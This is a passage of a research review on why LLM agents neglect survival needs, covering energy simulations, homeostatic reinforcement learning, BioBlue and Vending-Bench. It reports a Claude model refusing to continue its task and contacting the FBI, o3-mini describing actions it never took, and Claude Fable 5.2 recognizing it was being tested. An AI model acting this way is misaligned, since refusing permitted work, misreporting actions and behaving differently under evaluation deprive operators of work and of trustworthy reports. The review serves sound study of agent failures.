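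This is poor energy management rather than survival neglect. The agent kept taking the action that restores energy, but doing so used more energy than it could sustain. A prompt that emphasized survival more probably wouldn't help unless it also got the model to write less or choose better questions.

### What changed when agents lost their memory or had fewer jobs

Removing the agents' memory of past rounds led them to attempt harder questions. In the competitive version, hard questions rose from 38% to 57% of attempts. Hansen and colleagues conclude that agents normally use their record of past failures to judge which questions are worth trying.

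The results loosely fit the energy-budget rule. Gemma4-E4B, the small model that shut down when run without its memory, had been earning more energy than it spent, so it had little to gain from bigger risks. Qwen3-8B had been losing energy and always shut down when it had its memory, but it survived one full run without it. One run per model is very little evidence, and Qwen3-8B also spent less energy per round in this variant. The shift to harder questions was general across the agents, so they were not necessarily taking risks out of desperation.

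In another variant, Hansen and colleagues halved the number of questions to six per round. In the competitive version, the three small models again stayed active throughout, although the researchers had expected the agents to struggle. Qwen3-8B lasted about nine rounds instead of 14, while Qwen3.5-9B lasted about seven instead of five. The agents also used 16.5 fewer units per round on average, and about half of that reduction came while they were deciding what to do. Hansen and colleagues tentatively suggest that a shorter list made the decision easier.

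Scarcity may have done so little harm for a simpler reason. Each agent can attempt only one question per round, so six questions are still enough for five agents. The variant gave agents less choice and made them pick the same question more often, but it lowered their maximum combined earnings by only about a quarter, from 3,700 to 2,800 units per round. The number of food sources is a poor measure of scarcity if agents can use only one at a time.

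### Donations and sabotage

In the cooperative version, the goal is to maximize the total energy of all the agents, and some gave away energy they needed themselves. One was Gemma4-E4B, the self-sacrificing small model described earlier. Qwen3.5-4B, which donated in 9% of its actions, also shut down in one run. Neither model had shut down in the competitive version, where no agent donated.

Almost all the donations went to the two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which received 59 between them over five runs. Agents evidently donated to revive others after a shutdown, because when Hansen and colleagues removed the size charge, no agents shut down and none donated. The donations kept Qwen3-8B active for 19 rounds on average, up from 14, and Qwen3.5-9B for about ten, up from five.

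Donating was a poor way to increase the group's energy, though. In the cooperative version, no model earned as much energy as it spent. Qwen3.5-9B earned only 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so if it used a donation of 100 units to keep working, it would earn back about 36. The donor also gave up its chance to answer a question that round.

The donors therefore sacrificed their survival for a goal in their prompt, even though their method didn't serve that goal well. The same prompt also described staying active as their primary motivation, so they had to weigh the two instructions. The change in the stated goal, followed by many donations, explains Gemma4-E4B's energy graph better than the idea that it stopped caring for itself between versions, which an analyst might infer from the graph alone.

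Agents rarely sabotaged each other's income. In a further variant, an agent could spend 10 units to make one question worthless to anyone who attempted it. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times, all in the competitive version. Sabotage uses up the agent's turn, so an agent short of energy would give up a chance to earn in order to harm a rival. Agents did sometimes use the recommendations selfishly. In the competitive version, they more often steered several others towards the same question while avoiding it themselves, and some asked for donations.

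With only five runs per setting, the small differences between variants may be due to chance. All five models are also tiny by late-2026 standards, and Hansen and colleagues caution that rewording the prompt could change the agents' behaviour considerably. The finding that larger models waste more energy comes from comparing two models with three others, so it may reflect those particular models more than their size.

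### How to tell from a log

The first step is to compare the most energy an agent could have gained, given success rates the model has achieved, with the energy it needed to stay alive over the same period. A simple scripted agent can then be run in the same world, with the same starting reserves and energy requirements. The script only goes to the nearest energy source that it has enough energy to reach and use. If it survives, survival was possible for at least one agent. If it dies, a better strategy might still have worked, so the analyst would need to test others before concluding that survival was impossible.

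When an agent cannot gain energy as fast as it must use it, the log typically shows it continuing to work for energy while its reserves fall. Its successes only slow the decline, as in the habitat with the long travel time. Agents with different models and prompts die at similar points, and reducing the energy an action requires keeps them alive without any change to the prompt. The two larger models in the Energy Society show part of this pattern, but the smaller ones survived because they used less energy.

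When an agent had the resources to use a survival option but left it unused, its log shows resources left over at death, such as the three credits the invented surveyor never spent. The log also shows energy falling for long stretches while the agent does other things, even though an energy source is within reach. The evidence is stronger if the agent recharged earlier in the run and gained more than it spent, because this shows that it knew how to recharge and had the resources to do so. Leftover credits alone are weaker evidence, because the agent may have received them too late to get home or may not have known what they were for.

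The analyst has to check at every turn whether the agent could still survive, because it can lose that option long before it dies. In the habitat with the short travel time, the journey to the next patch uses 20 units of energy, so a forager that sits in an empty patch until it has 15 left can no longer survive the trip. If it then sets off and dies on the way, the end of its log looks like a failed attempt in a world where survival was impossible. The neglect happened earlier, while it still had enough energy to reach the next patch. To find it, the analyst has to work backwards to the last turn at which the agent could have saved itself and look at what it did instead.

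## Checking whether the agent regulates a need: homeostatic reinforcement learning

An agent that could have survived may have died because it didn't regulate its energy, meaning that a falling level never made it more likely to recharge. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a mathematical theory of how animals learn to regulate their needs, gives an analyst a precise description of regulation to compare with an agent's log.

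In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

The designer of such a system normally decides what earns a reward. In the homeostatic version, rewards come from the agent's own needs.

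### From Hull's drives to a formula for reward

In 1943, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that animals learn to do whatever reduces their drives, such as hunger and thirst. His theory dominated research on motivation for the next two decades. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) expressed the idea as a formula that a learning algorithm can use. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) added simulations of animal experiments and a full proof of the main result.

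Their formula for drive is

D(H) = (Σ |h* − h|^n)^(1/m)

where H is the list of the agent's current levels (energy, water and so on), h is one of those levels, h* is its set point, and the sum covers all the needs. The constants n and m control how steeply drive rises as the levels move away from their set points. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D(now) − D(next)

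With a single need and n/m = 2, drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the set point is 100 and the agent's energy is 90, drive is 10² = 100. A meal of 10 units reduces it to zero, so the reward is 100. At an energy of 20, the same meal reduces drive from 80² = 6,400 to 70² = 4,900, so the reward is 1,500. At the set point, the reward is −100, because the meal leaves the agent 10 units too high.

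Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1, which makes the formula match several other findings about animals, such as that thirst makes them respond less to food. With n = 4 and m = 2, the meal worth 1,500 to a hungry agent is worth only about 990 if the agent is also 80 units short of water.

The formula also makes agents cautious. At an energy of 20, a guaranteed meal of 10 is worth 1,500, while an even chance of a meal of 20 or nothing is worth 1,400 on average. Under the energy-budget rule from foraging theory, the gamble is sometimes the better choice. The drive formula has no deadline or extra penalty for reaching zero, so an agent that follows it can make the wrong choice when it is close to death.

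Keramati and Gutkin add that the reward depends on what the animal expects an outcome to do for it. In an experiment they discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount directly into their stomachs. They propose that animals use taste to estimate how far a drink will reduce their thirst. A strong drive therefore won't make an agent recharge if it doesn't know what the recharging tool does.

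### Why seeking this reward keeps needs near their set points

An agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its needs as close as possible to their set points over time. To prove this, let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive after one step, and so on. Let S be the discounted sum of all the later drives:

S = D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …

The agent's total discounted reward is

R = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

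The positive terms add up to D₀ + γS, and the negative terms add up to S. Therefore

R = D₀ − (1 − γ)S = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σ γ^t D(t+1)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so maximizing R minimizes S.

The result depends on discounting. If γ is 1, the intermediate drives cancel, and the total reward is the starting drive minus the final one. An agent that lets its energy fall from 90 to 20 and then restores it to 90 would earn the same total as one that stayed at 90, although the first agent came much closer to dying.

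Keramati and Gutkin prove the result for agents that eventually reach their set points, so the proof does not cover agents that die before doing so. The reward formula still handles death sensibly. Rewards stop when the run ends, which gives the same total as if the drive stayed at its final level forever and every later reward were zero. Dying at zero energy is therefore equivalent to being stuck permanently with a drive of 10,000. If a designer instead penalized the agent for its drive at every step until death, a hungry agent would have a reason to die early.

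### How discounting can undervalue a distant meal

Discounting can also make an agent neglect a need that takes a long time to meet. Suppose an agent with an energy of 20 can either eat a snack now that adds 1 unit of energy or work for 480 steps to earn a meal that adds 50. Kade took 120 actions a day in the Claude town, so 480 steps would be four days' work at that rate. For simplicity, assume that energy doesn't fall in the meantime.

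The snack is worth 80² − 79² = 159. The meal would be worth 80² − 30² = 5,500 if it were available immediately. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of 480 steps reduces its value to about 44, so the agent takes the snack. With a factor of 0.999, the meal is worth about 3,400, and the agent goes to work.

If energy did fall during those four days, the agent would discount the danger of starving in the same way. An agent can therefore respond well to hunger when food is nearby and still fail to start the long task that would keep it alive. In Emergence AI's town, where agents wait days for a chance to earn more credits, regulating energy well in the short term would not be enough.

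### Objections and later versions

Hull's critics pointed out that animals often eat, drink or warm themselves before they have any deficit. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which researchers gave rats a distinctive cue before injecting them with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day, the rats got the cue without the ethanol and their temperature rose above normal, suggesting that they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent that maximized drive reduction learned the same response, because preparing for the cold reduced its total deviation from normal temperature later. A language model agent would do something similar if it recharged at 60% energy before a long trip, and an analyst who counted only recharges at low energy would miss it.

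Another objection was that people work for money even though it doesn't directly reduce any drive. Reinforcement learning can explain this, because an agent that learns that credits lead to energy also learns to value credits. But Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover rewards with no set point, such as novelty or company, and that it assumes the agent observes its internal state accurately.

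Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, object that needs in the original theory change only when the agent acts, so an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing forever. The original theory also discounts by the number of steps, so an action that lasts a minute counts the same as one that lasts eight hours. In their continuous-time version, the agent's internal levels change even when it does nothing, it has to rest when exhausted, and it minimizes its cumulative drive, discounted by elapsed time. Their simulated agent starts without knowing how its body or surroundings work, and learns behaviour that helps it survive.

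Other researchers have combined the theory with deep learning, which uses large neural networks. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), describes agents that learn from camera images and a version that runs on real robots. Some simulated agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to reach food. The review also describes a system with a separate learner for each need, all competing to choose the next action. This design explored and adapted better in complex environments. Meeting several needs at once is harder than meeting one, because an agent that has found water must stay near it while searching for food.

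### What a language model agent has instead of a drive

A language model agent has no built-in drive and reads its energy level from a line of text such as "Energy 20%". In the example above, drive is 64 times as high at an energy of 20 as at 90, but the text for the two levels differs in only one digit. Developers may have used reinforcement learning to train the model, but that training ended before the run began, so a number that the scaffold labels "reward" is only more text in the prompt.

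Any urgency must therefore come from the model's training or from the prompt. Training text includes a great deal about hunger and flat batteries, so the model may well treat a low number as a reason to act. The scaffold can also state the urgency in the prompt, as Emergence AI's does with urgency labels and emergency messages. These serve roughly the same purpose as a drive formula if the model responds to them.

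The agents in the theory also get far more practice than a language model agent, which usually has one run and can't learn from its own death. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point and took a million steps. It never strayed more than 40 units away, because it learned from small deviations that larger ones would be worse.

An analyst can check a log for regulation by grouping the turns by energy level and calculating how often the agent took a step towards restoring its energy at each level. An agent that heads home to recharge on 2% of turns above 60, 15% of turns between 30 and 60, and 70% of turns below 30 appears to regulate its energy. An agent that heads home on 10% of turns at every level does not appear to, although it may survive if recharging is easy.

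A steady decline in energy can make this test misleading. If energy falls by 5 every turn, an agent that recharges every tenth turn out of habit will always do so at the same level, and its log will look like perfect regulation. To distinguish habit from regulation, the analyst needs energy to change in ways the agent can't predict.

### BioBlue: holding one need or two

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) describes a test with such unpredictable changes. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, two small models from 2024, on four tasks. Each model made ten 100-step attempts at each task, and every prompt included the full history of that attempt.

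In the simplest task, the model has to hold one internal level near a target. At each step it reads the current level and its latest rewards, and replies with the number of potatoes it wants to eat. A random change then moves the level up or down. Food is unlimited, so the model can always correct a shortage. If the level is too high, the model has to eat nothing and wait. A harder version has two independent levels, A and B, each with a target of 100, and the model replies with two numbers.

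The other two tasks don't involve internal needs. In one, the model harvests a resource that regrows more slowly if too little remains. In the other, it splits at most ten units per step between two totals. The reward for adding to either total shrinks as that total grows, so the best strategy is to keep them balanced.

The paper doesn't give the number of attempts each model failed. The project's code repository, levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, gives only a verdict in words for each model on each task. The table summarizes these verdicts.

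| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one need near its target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Hold two needs near their targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | Partly failed | Partly failed |
| Balance two growing totals | Failed | Mostly succeeded with a hint that balance pays, failed without it |

In a post about the *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* project, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue that averages would hide the failures, because failures start at different steps and can affect either need. This is a good reason not to average the levels, but it doesn't rule out counting how many of the ten attempts failed. Some attempts at the harder tasks succeeded to the end, and without a count readers can't tell whether this was rare or common.

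In the two-need failures, both models let one level climb far above its target. Sometimes a model stopped correcting a level that had drifted from its target, and in one attempt it stopped correcting both levels. Claude 3.5 Haiku spent part of one attempt using only the amounts 0 and 7, whatever the size of the shortage. Pihlakas and colleagues report that a model usually didn't recover once it had begun to fail.

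The context window was far from full when these failures began, so there was still room for the instructions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that failures emerged only after long periods of correct behaviour, but the starting point varies more than that in their own examples. In three printed GPT-4o mini attempts, they mark the overeating as starting at steps 8, 42 and 67. In an attempt at the balancing task, the same model started to go wrong at step 2.

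### What the logs show about repetition

The table shows selected steps from the most extreme attempt, which is also the most informative. The last two columns give each level's distance from its target after the step.

| Step | Eaten for A | Eaten for B | A, distance from target | B, distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 287 |
| 29 | 0 | 10 | −2 | 298 |
| 30 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 301 |
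| 31 | 0 | 15 | 6 | 309 |
| 32 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 327 |
| 33 | 0 | 25 | 7 | 354 |
| 98 | 0 | 320 | 0 | 10,657 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | 10,984 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 10,978 |

GPT-4o mini overfed B, which ended nearly 11,000 units too high, but it still regulated A and held it close to its target. In every pair of consecutive steps the paper prints from step 8 on, the model fed A if A had just fallen below its target, and otherwise fed B. At step 100 it corrected a shortage of 6 in A by eating exactly 6.

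Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare such failures to a runaway optimizer, an agent that pursues one quantity without limit. The logs fit this description poorly. Food was unlimited, so an agent trying to maximize B could have eaten a million units at once. Instead, from step 31 on, GPT-4o mini raised its portion by 5 each time it fed B. In another attempt, its portions for B fell from 10 to 3, one unit at a time, while B was more than 200 units too high. A maximizer would have had no reason to eat less. The pattern doesn't fit a regulator either, since a regulator would have stopped eating.

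Both sequences look like number patterns that the model continued. A language model learns to predict how a text continues, and in BioBlue much of that text was a list of the model's own earlier answers. The balancing task produced the same kind of pattern. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini reduced the amount it gave A by one unit per step, from 5 to 0, and then gave A nothing for the remaining 94 steps, even though the prompt included the hint that balancing is rewarded.

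Pihlakas and Kuriakose call this self-imitation drift and list it among several possible causes. A reworded abstract of *BioBlue* makes it the main hypothesis but leaves open why the failures appear only with several objectives. Pihlakas and colleagues cite related results. Thomas Schmied and others found in 2025 that language models tend to favour actions that appear often in their context. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a prompt with hundreds of examples of bad behaviour can lead a model to imitate it, and that the effect grows with the number of examples. In a long run, an agent's own past actions supply such examples.

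Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that the models found it hard to wait when they had two needs to manage. This fits the table, in which GPT-4o mini fed B whenever A needed nothing. In the one-need task, the same models had no trouble answering 0. Both explanations could be true, since difficulty with waiting could have started the overeating and repetition could have kept it going.

A third suggestion is that if developers add up the scores for different goals during training, a model may learn that doing very well on one goal makes up for ignoring another. This could explain why the models neglected one total in the balancing task, but it doesn't explain the overeating, which lowered the score for B without improving the score for A. Finally, a long, monotonous task might change the model's internal activity in a way that resembles stress or boredom. The printed logs can't show whether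 this happens, because they contain only what the model wrote.

An agent can neglect a need because it keeps repeating its earlier actions. This is a different problem from context dilution, in which other text weakens the influence of a goal. To check a log for repetition, an analyst can find the turns when the agent needed to change its behavior because of its energy level, and count how often it kept repeating its previous pattern. If the agent's last few actions predict the next one better than its energy level does, it has probably stopped regulating the need.

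### Whether the scoring caused the overeating

BioBlue's scoring gave the models some reason to eat. They earned 1 point for each unit eaten and lost 10 points for each unit of deviation outside a tolerated band of 10. Keramati and Gutkin analyse a similar case, in which very tasty food brings a bonus T whether or not the animal is hungry. With a squared drive, a bonus of T for a meal of size K has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). Their simulated animals overate, but only up to a higher level.

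A bonus of 1 point per unit would raise the set point in their model by half a unit. Under BioBlue's rules, the same bonus makes the top of the tolerated band slightly better than the middle. Both effects are far too small to justify what GPT-4o mini did. At step 99 of the attempt in the table, it earned 325 points for eating and lost about 110,000 for the deviation in B.

The bonus might still have misled the models. The prompt described rewards for changes in the agent's internal state and for its actions but didn't give the formula, so the models had to work out the scoring from the numbers they read. A model that responded to the small positive number but not the large negative one might keep eating. However, the one-need prompt described the same two kinds of reward, and the models mostly succeeded there, so the bonus can't be the whole explanation. Pihlakas and Kuriakose leave open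 what would happen if the models saw only their levels and no rewards. Removing only the eating bonus would test its effect more directly.

### Newer models and survival needs

Both BioBlue models are old by late-2026 standards, and they had to answer with numbers alone, so they couldn't reason in writing first. A newer model that reasons before each answer might detect that B was already thousands of units too high. Pihlakas and Kuriakose worry that reasoning models could instead be more prone to repetition, since they sometimes go over the same problem repeatedly before answering. The test is easy to repeat on newer models, because the four programs are only 250 to 300 lines long and the model can be changed in a settings file. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) also provides more complex grid worlds with similar themes.

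Repetition remains a problem for more recent agents. *BixBench3* (2026) tests agents on long computational biology tasks and uses a language model to label their mistakes. Loops in which an agent kept retrying the same thing were about 2.2 times as common in the lowest-scoring attempts as in all attempts, and none of the 65 highest-scoring attempts contained one. An agent may loop because it is already stuck, so the loops may be a symptom of failure as much as a cause. These agents also had no survival need to regulate.

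BioBlue has no death either, and its most dramatic failures involved eating too much, which is almost the opposite of letting energy run out. Its clearest lesson for survival neglect is that two small models from 2024 could generally hold a single need near its target when the prompt contained little else and the model could correct a shortage by giving one number. GPT-5-mini can probably do the same, since it is a later model from the company that made GPT-4o mini. In Emergence AI's town, though, GPT-5-mini agents had to go home and pay for a recharge, and their prompts contained much more than an energy level.

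Repetition might still have contributed to the deaths in that town. If an agent's stored memories mostly described talking or waiting, the model might have continued the pattern. That would fit the estimate of only about seven actions a day. But the town's scaffold supplies selected memories and summaries, which give a model less of a pattern to copy than BioBlue's complete list of past answers. The full logs would show whether the agents' actions changed as their energy fell.

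## Checking whether the need lost out to other text, at once or over a long run

An agent may regulate its energy when the prompt contains little else but neglect it in a fuller prompt. Other text can outweigh the energy level within a single turn, or gradually over a run as the agent's history grows. A full context window can't be the only cause, because the models in BioBlue stopped regulating their needs while most of the window was still empty.

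### How a status line competes with instructions

Goal salience is how strongly a stated goal affects the model's next action, compared with everything else in the prompt. Survival needs often have low salience because of how scaffolds present them. The model can act directly on an instruction such as "vote on the open proposals", but to act on a status line such as "Energy 20%", it first has to infer that its energy will keep falling, that it can recharge, and that the first step is to walk home. A role gives the model another reason to do something else.

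A need that takes several steps to meet is especially likely to lose out, because the model chooses again at every turn. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance each turn of acting on its need for energy, and otherwise acts on its role. If recharging takes one action, the agent will recharge within ten turns 97% of the time. If it takes five actions, the agent will finish within ten turns only 15% of the time, even though the need is just as salient and the actions don't have to be consecutive.

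An emergency message may come too late to help. If it raises the agent's chance of taking a needed action each turn from 30% to 90% when six turns are left, the agent completes the five actions 89% of the time. With four turns left, the agent can't complete them even if it takes one every turn.

A few words of role text can greatly change behaviour. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment modelled on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for a bigger reward. "Survival" here is a statistical term for not having eaten yet. The researchers ran 19,200 agents for up to 19 simulated minutes under 64 combinations of conditions. About 24% ate the treat, half of them at the start.

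The agent's persona made the biggest difference. In any given minute, the odds of eating the treat were 66 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult. If an adult's chance of eating were 0.1% per minute, about 2% of adults and 70% of children would eat within 19 minutes. Agents with a neutral attitude to the treat had 3% of the odds of agents that craved it. When the researchers removed both age and appetite from the personas, almost every agent waited to the end. Requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds of eating by 42%.

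Eating the treat may be a good way to play a child who craves it, so these agents weren't necessarily failing at their task. The test also differs from a survival goal because the agents had to hold back, while an agent that needs energy has to act. Still, the experiment shows that a short description of a character can outweigh a delayed benefit, which is a risk for an agent whose role encourages it to gamble with its resources.

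### Knowing the right action and taking another

An agent may also work out what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this gap between knowing and doing with a simple game. The model repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with a different average reward, and tries to earn as much as possible. It must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

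A standard method for this game, called upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score. In its usual form, the score is

x + √(2 ln t / n)

where x is the button's average reward so far, t the total number of presses and n the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term favours buttons the player has rarely pressed, and the player tries every untried button first.

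Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and then press the button with the highest score. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. The model identified the right button in its written reasoning 87% of the time. When the reasoning was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction) it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

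An agent that has never used the recharging tool might write that it needs to recharge but then return to a familiar action. An analyst who reads only its notes would conclude that it was managing its energy.

The models' main weakness was that they tried too few new actions. With ten buttons, the larger Gemma2 models tried about 65% of them when they reasoned in writing and 25% when they didn't. When Schmied and colleagues made the 27B model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB. Further training with reinforcement learning made the smallest model explore more, but still too little.

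Gemma2 dates from 2024, and Schmied and colleagues did not test the leading models of their time, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to an agent of late 2026. But the gap itself also appears in some 2025 models, in the trading experiments described below.

### How a line can lose influence as the prompt grows

Context dilution is the loss of influence of one piece of text as other text accumulates around it. One possible source is attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different parts of its context. For each new token, the model compares its current state with every earlier token and gives each one a score. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

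wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, wᵢ is its weight, and the sum covers all the tokens. A token with a higher weight contributes more to the result.

For a simplified example, treat the energy line as a single token, and suppose its score is 8 higher than that of every other token. Its weight among N tokens is then

w = e⁸ / (e⁸ + N − 1)

Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the line gets about 60% of the weight in a prompt of 2,000 tokens, 23% in one of 10,000, and 3% in one of 100,000. Its score is the same in each case, but the small contributions of the other tokens add up. To keep 60% of the weight among 100,000 tokens, the line would need a lead of about 12.

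Printing the line again increases its total weight, but if the scaffold keeps old prompts in the history, the context may contain "Energy 90", "Energy 60" and "Energy 20" at once. Only the last is current, and the model has to give it more weight than the others.

Real models differ from this example in several ways. They have many attention mechanisms, in parallel and in successive layers, each with its own scores. One may give almost all its weight to the energy line while another ignores it. Irrelevant tokens don't all get the same score, so 98,000 tokens of old conversation may matter very little if the model has learned to give them very low scores. Later layers can amplify a small contribution, so a token with little weight can still have a large influence. The model can also repeat its energy level in its reasoning, which puts the information close to where it chooses an action.

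The example therefore shows how dilution could happen, but finding out how much occurs in a particular model requires measuring how agents behave as their contexts grow.

### What shortening a history can remove

A scaffold can also remove a line completely. Suppose the invented surveyor's scaffold, which stored the memory "Energy 40, recharge later", replaces the first 12 turns with a summary: "Surveyed the library and wrote up notes. Next: interview residents." The summary is accurate and useful for the survey, but it omits the plan to recharge. If the scaffold writes each new summary from the previous one, later summaries will omit the plan too. Even if each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a particular detail, the detail has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them.

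This can remove what the agent has learned about how to achieve a goal, such as where to recharge or whom to ask for credits, but not the goal itself if the scaffold prints it in full every turn.

Saved notes help only if the agent reads them. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents that saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history but could store unlimited notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day but never retrieved one. A person who did the same task used the notes for details such as suppliers' email addresses and account numbers.

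### Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI testing company Andon Labs, designed Vending-Bench to test whether agents can keep doing simple work for a long time. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders products by email, and instructs a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect cash. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculates daily sales from price, weather, season and the choice of products.

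The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. The simulation ends early if the agent can't pay for ten days in a row, so money is a survival need. The need isn't very pressing, though. An agent that did nothing could pay for 250 days, and even the longest run, by OpenAI's o3-mini, covered only 222 days before reaching the limit of 2,000 messages. An agent could abandon its business and still be solvent at the end, so the day sales stop is a better sign of neglect than the day money runs out.

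The table gives averages over five runs per model. Net worth includes cash and unsold products.

| Model | Final net worth | Days until sales stopped | Days until the window was full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | 86 | 52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | 8 | 32 |
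| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The human made one five-hour attempt, finished with $844 and was still selling at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with more on average, but sold nothing in its worst run.

Most failures started when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the agent wrongly assumed, on the morning of that date, that the products had already arrived. When the second agent reported that there was nothing to stock, the first agent looked for an elaborate explanation instead of waiting a few hours.

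In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, this mistake led the agent to declare its business closed. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a crime. It then refused to continue, although it still had $476. The developers had given it the correct rule for termination, but it had also misremembered that rule, believing that ten days without sales would end the run.

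Other agents' failures resemble those reported from Emergence AI's town. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its starting money. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions in ordinary text instead of calling the tools. An analyst who read only those messages might think the agent was carrying out the actions.

Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped running its business and wrote hundreds of messages of complaints and stories about itself. It then worked out from the date of an email that its products had arrived, and made some sales.

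Backlund and Petersson also varied the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. At $5, every run ended within 100 days. With no fee, sales did not increase, so the fee wasn't what kept the agent from selling more. The agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

### Whether failures began when the window filled up

If a full context window caused the failures, sales should stop at about the time the window fills. Backlund and Petersson compared the average times of these two events across the nine models and found a correlation of only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They conclude that growing input length can't be the whole explanation.

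The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because removing one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to about 0.81. Even the higher correlation wouldn't show that full windows cause failures, because a model that sends fewer messages per simulated day will take more days both to fill its window and to reach any failure that depends on the number of messages. The averages also don't show whether the two events coincided in any particular run.

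A full context window can't explain the failures in general. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled. The models' technical limits can't explain the failures in general either, because the window was limited to 30,000 tokens and all these models could read at least 100,000.

More text may still make an agent worse. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger windows. This fits context dilution, but a larger window also contains more of the agent's past mistakes. Once an agent has written dozens of messages about a failed business, it reads those messages before choosing its next action. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the length of the history without changing its content,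 or the reverse.

### Current models on Vending-Bench

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the newer version of the test, which lasts a simulated year. This version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, but also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In the original test, all models used their tools much less after about 120 days. Andon Labs reports that the top models in the new version use their tools at a steady rate all year.

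As of mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with an average of $16,484, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Weaker models still lose money. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), xAI's Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537, but its predecessor Grok 4.3 finished with $35 of its original $500.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The best models stay active for a year but earn only about a quarter of that, so staying active and running the business well are evidently separate abilities.

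Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th with $9,628, mostly for reasons other than forgetting its goal. 新智元 reports that it recognized the test, suspected that bankrupt suppliers and customer complaints were staged, and placed only small orders. Andon Labs considers this caution only part of the explanation. The model also negotiated poorly, paying about 40% more for the same goods, and had trouble remembering things. Its score alone would not have revealed these causes. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, makes the same point about long-running agents in general, that final outcomes do little to explain why they succeed or fail.

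### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Goal drift occurs when an agent's actions come to serve a different goal over a run, without a new instruction. To measure it, researchers need an environment where actions for one goal clearly differ from actions for another. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) uses one built around a fictional investment firm.

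The agent manages the firm's portfolio, and its goal, set in the prompt, is either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Every stock has either high profits and high emissions or low profits and low emissions, so no purchase serves both goals. Each step represents a quarter of a year. The agent reads news and emails, checks stocks, then buys and sells.

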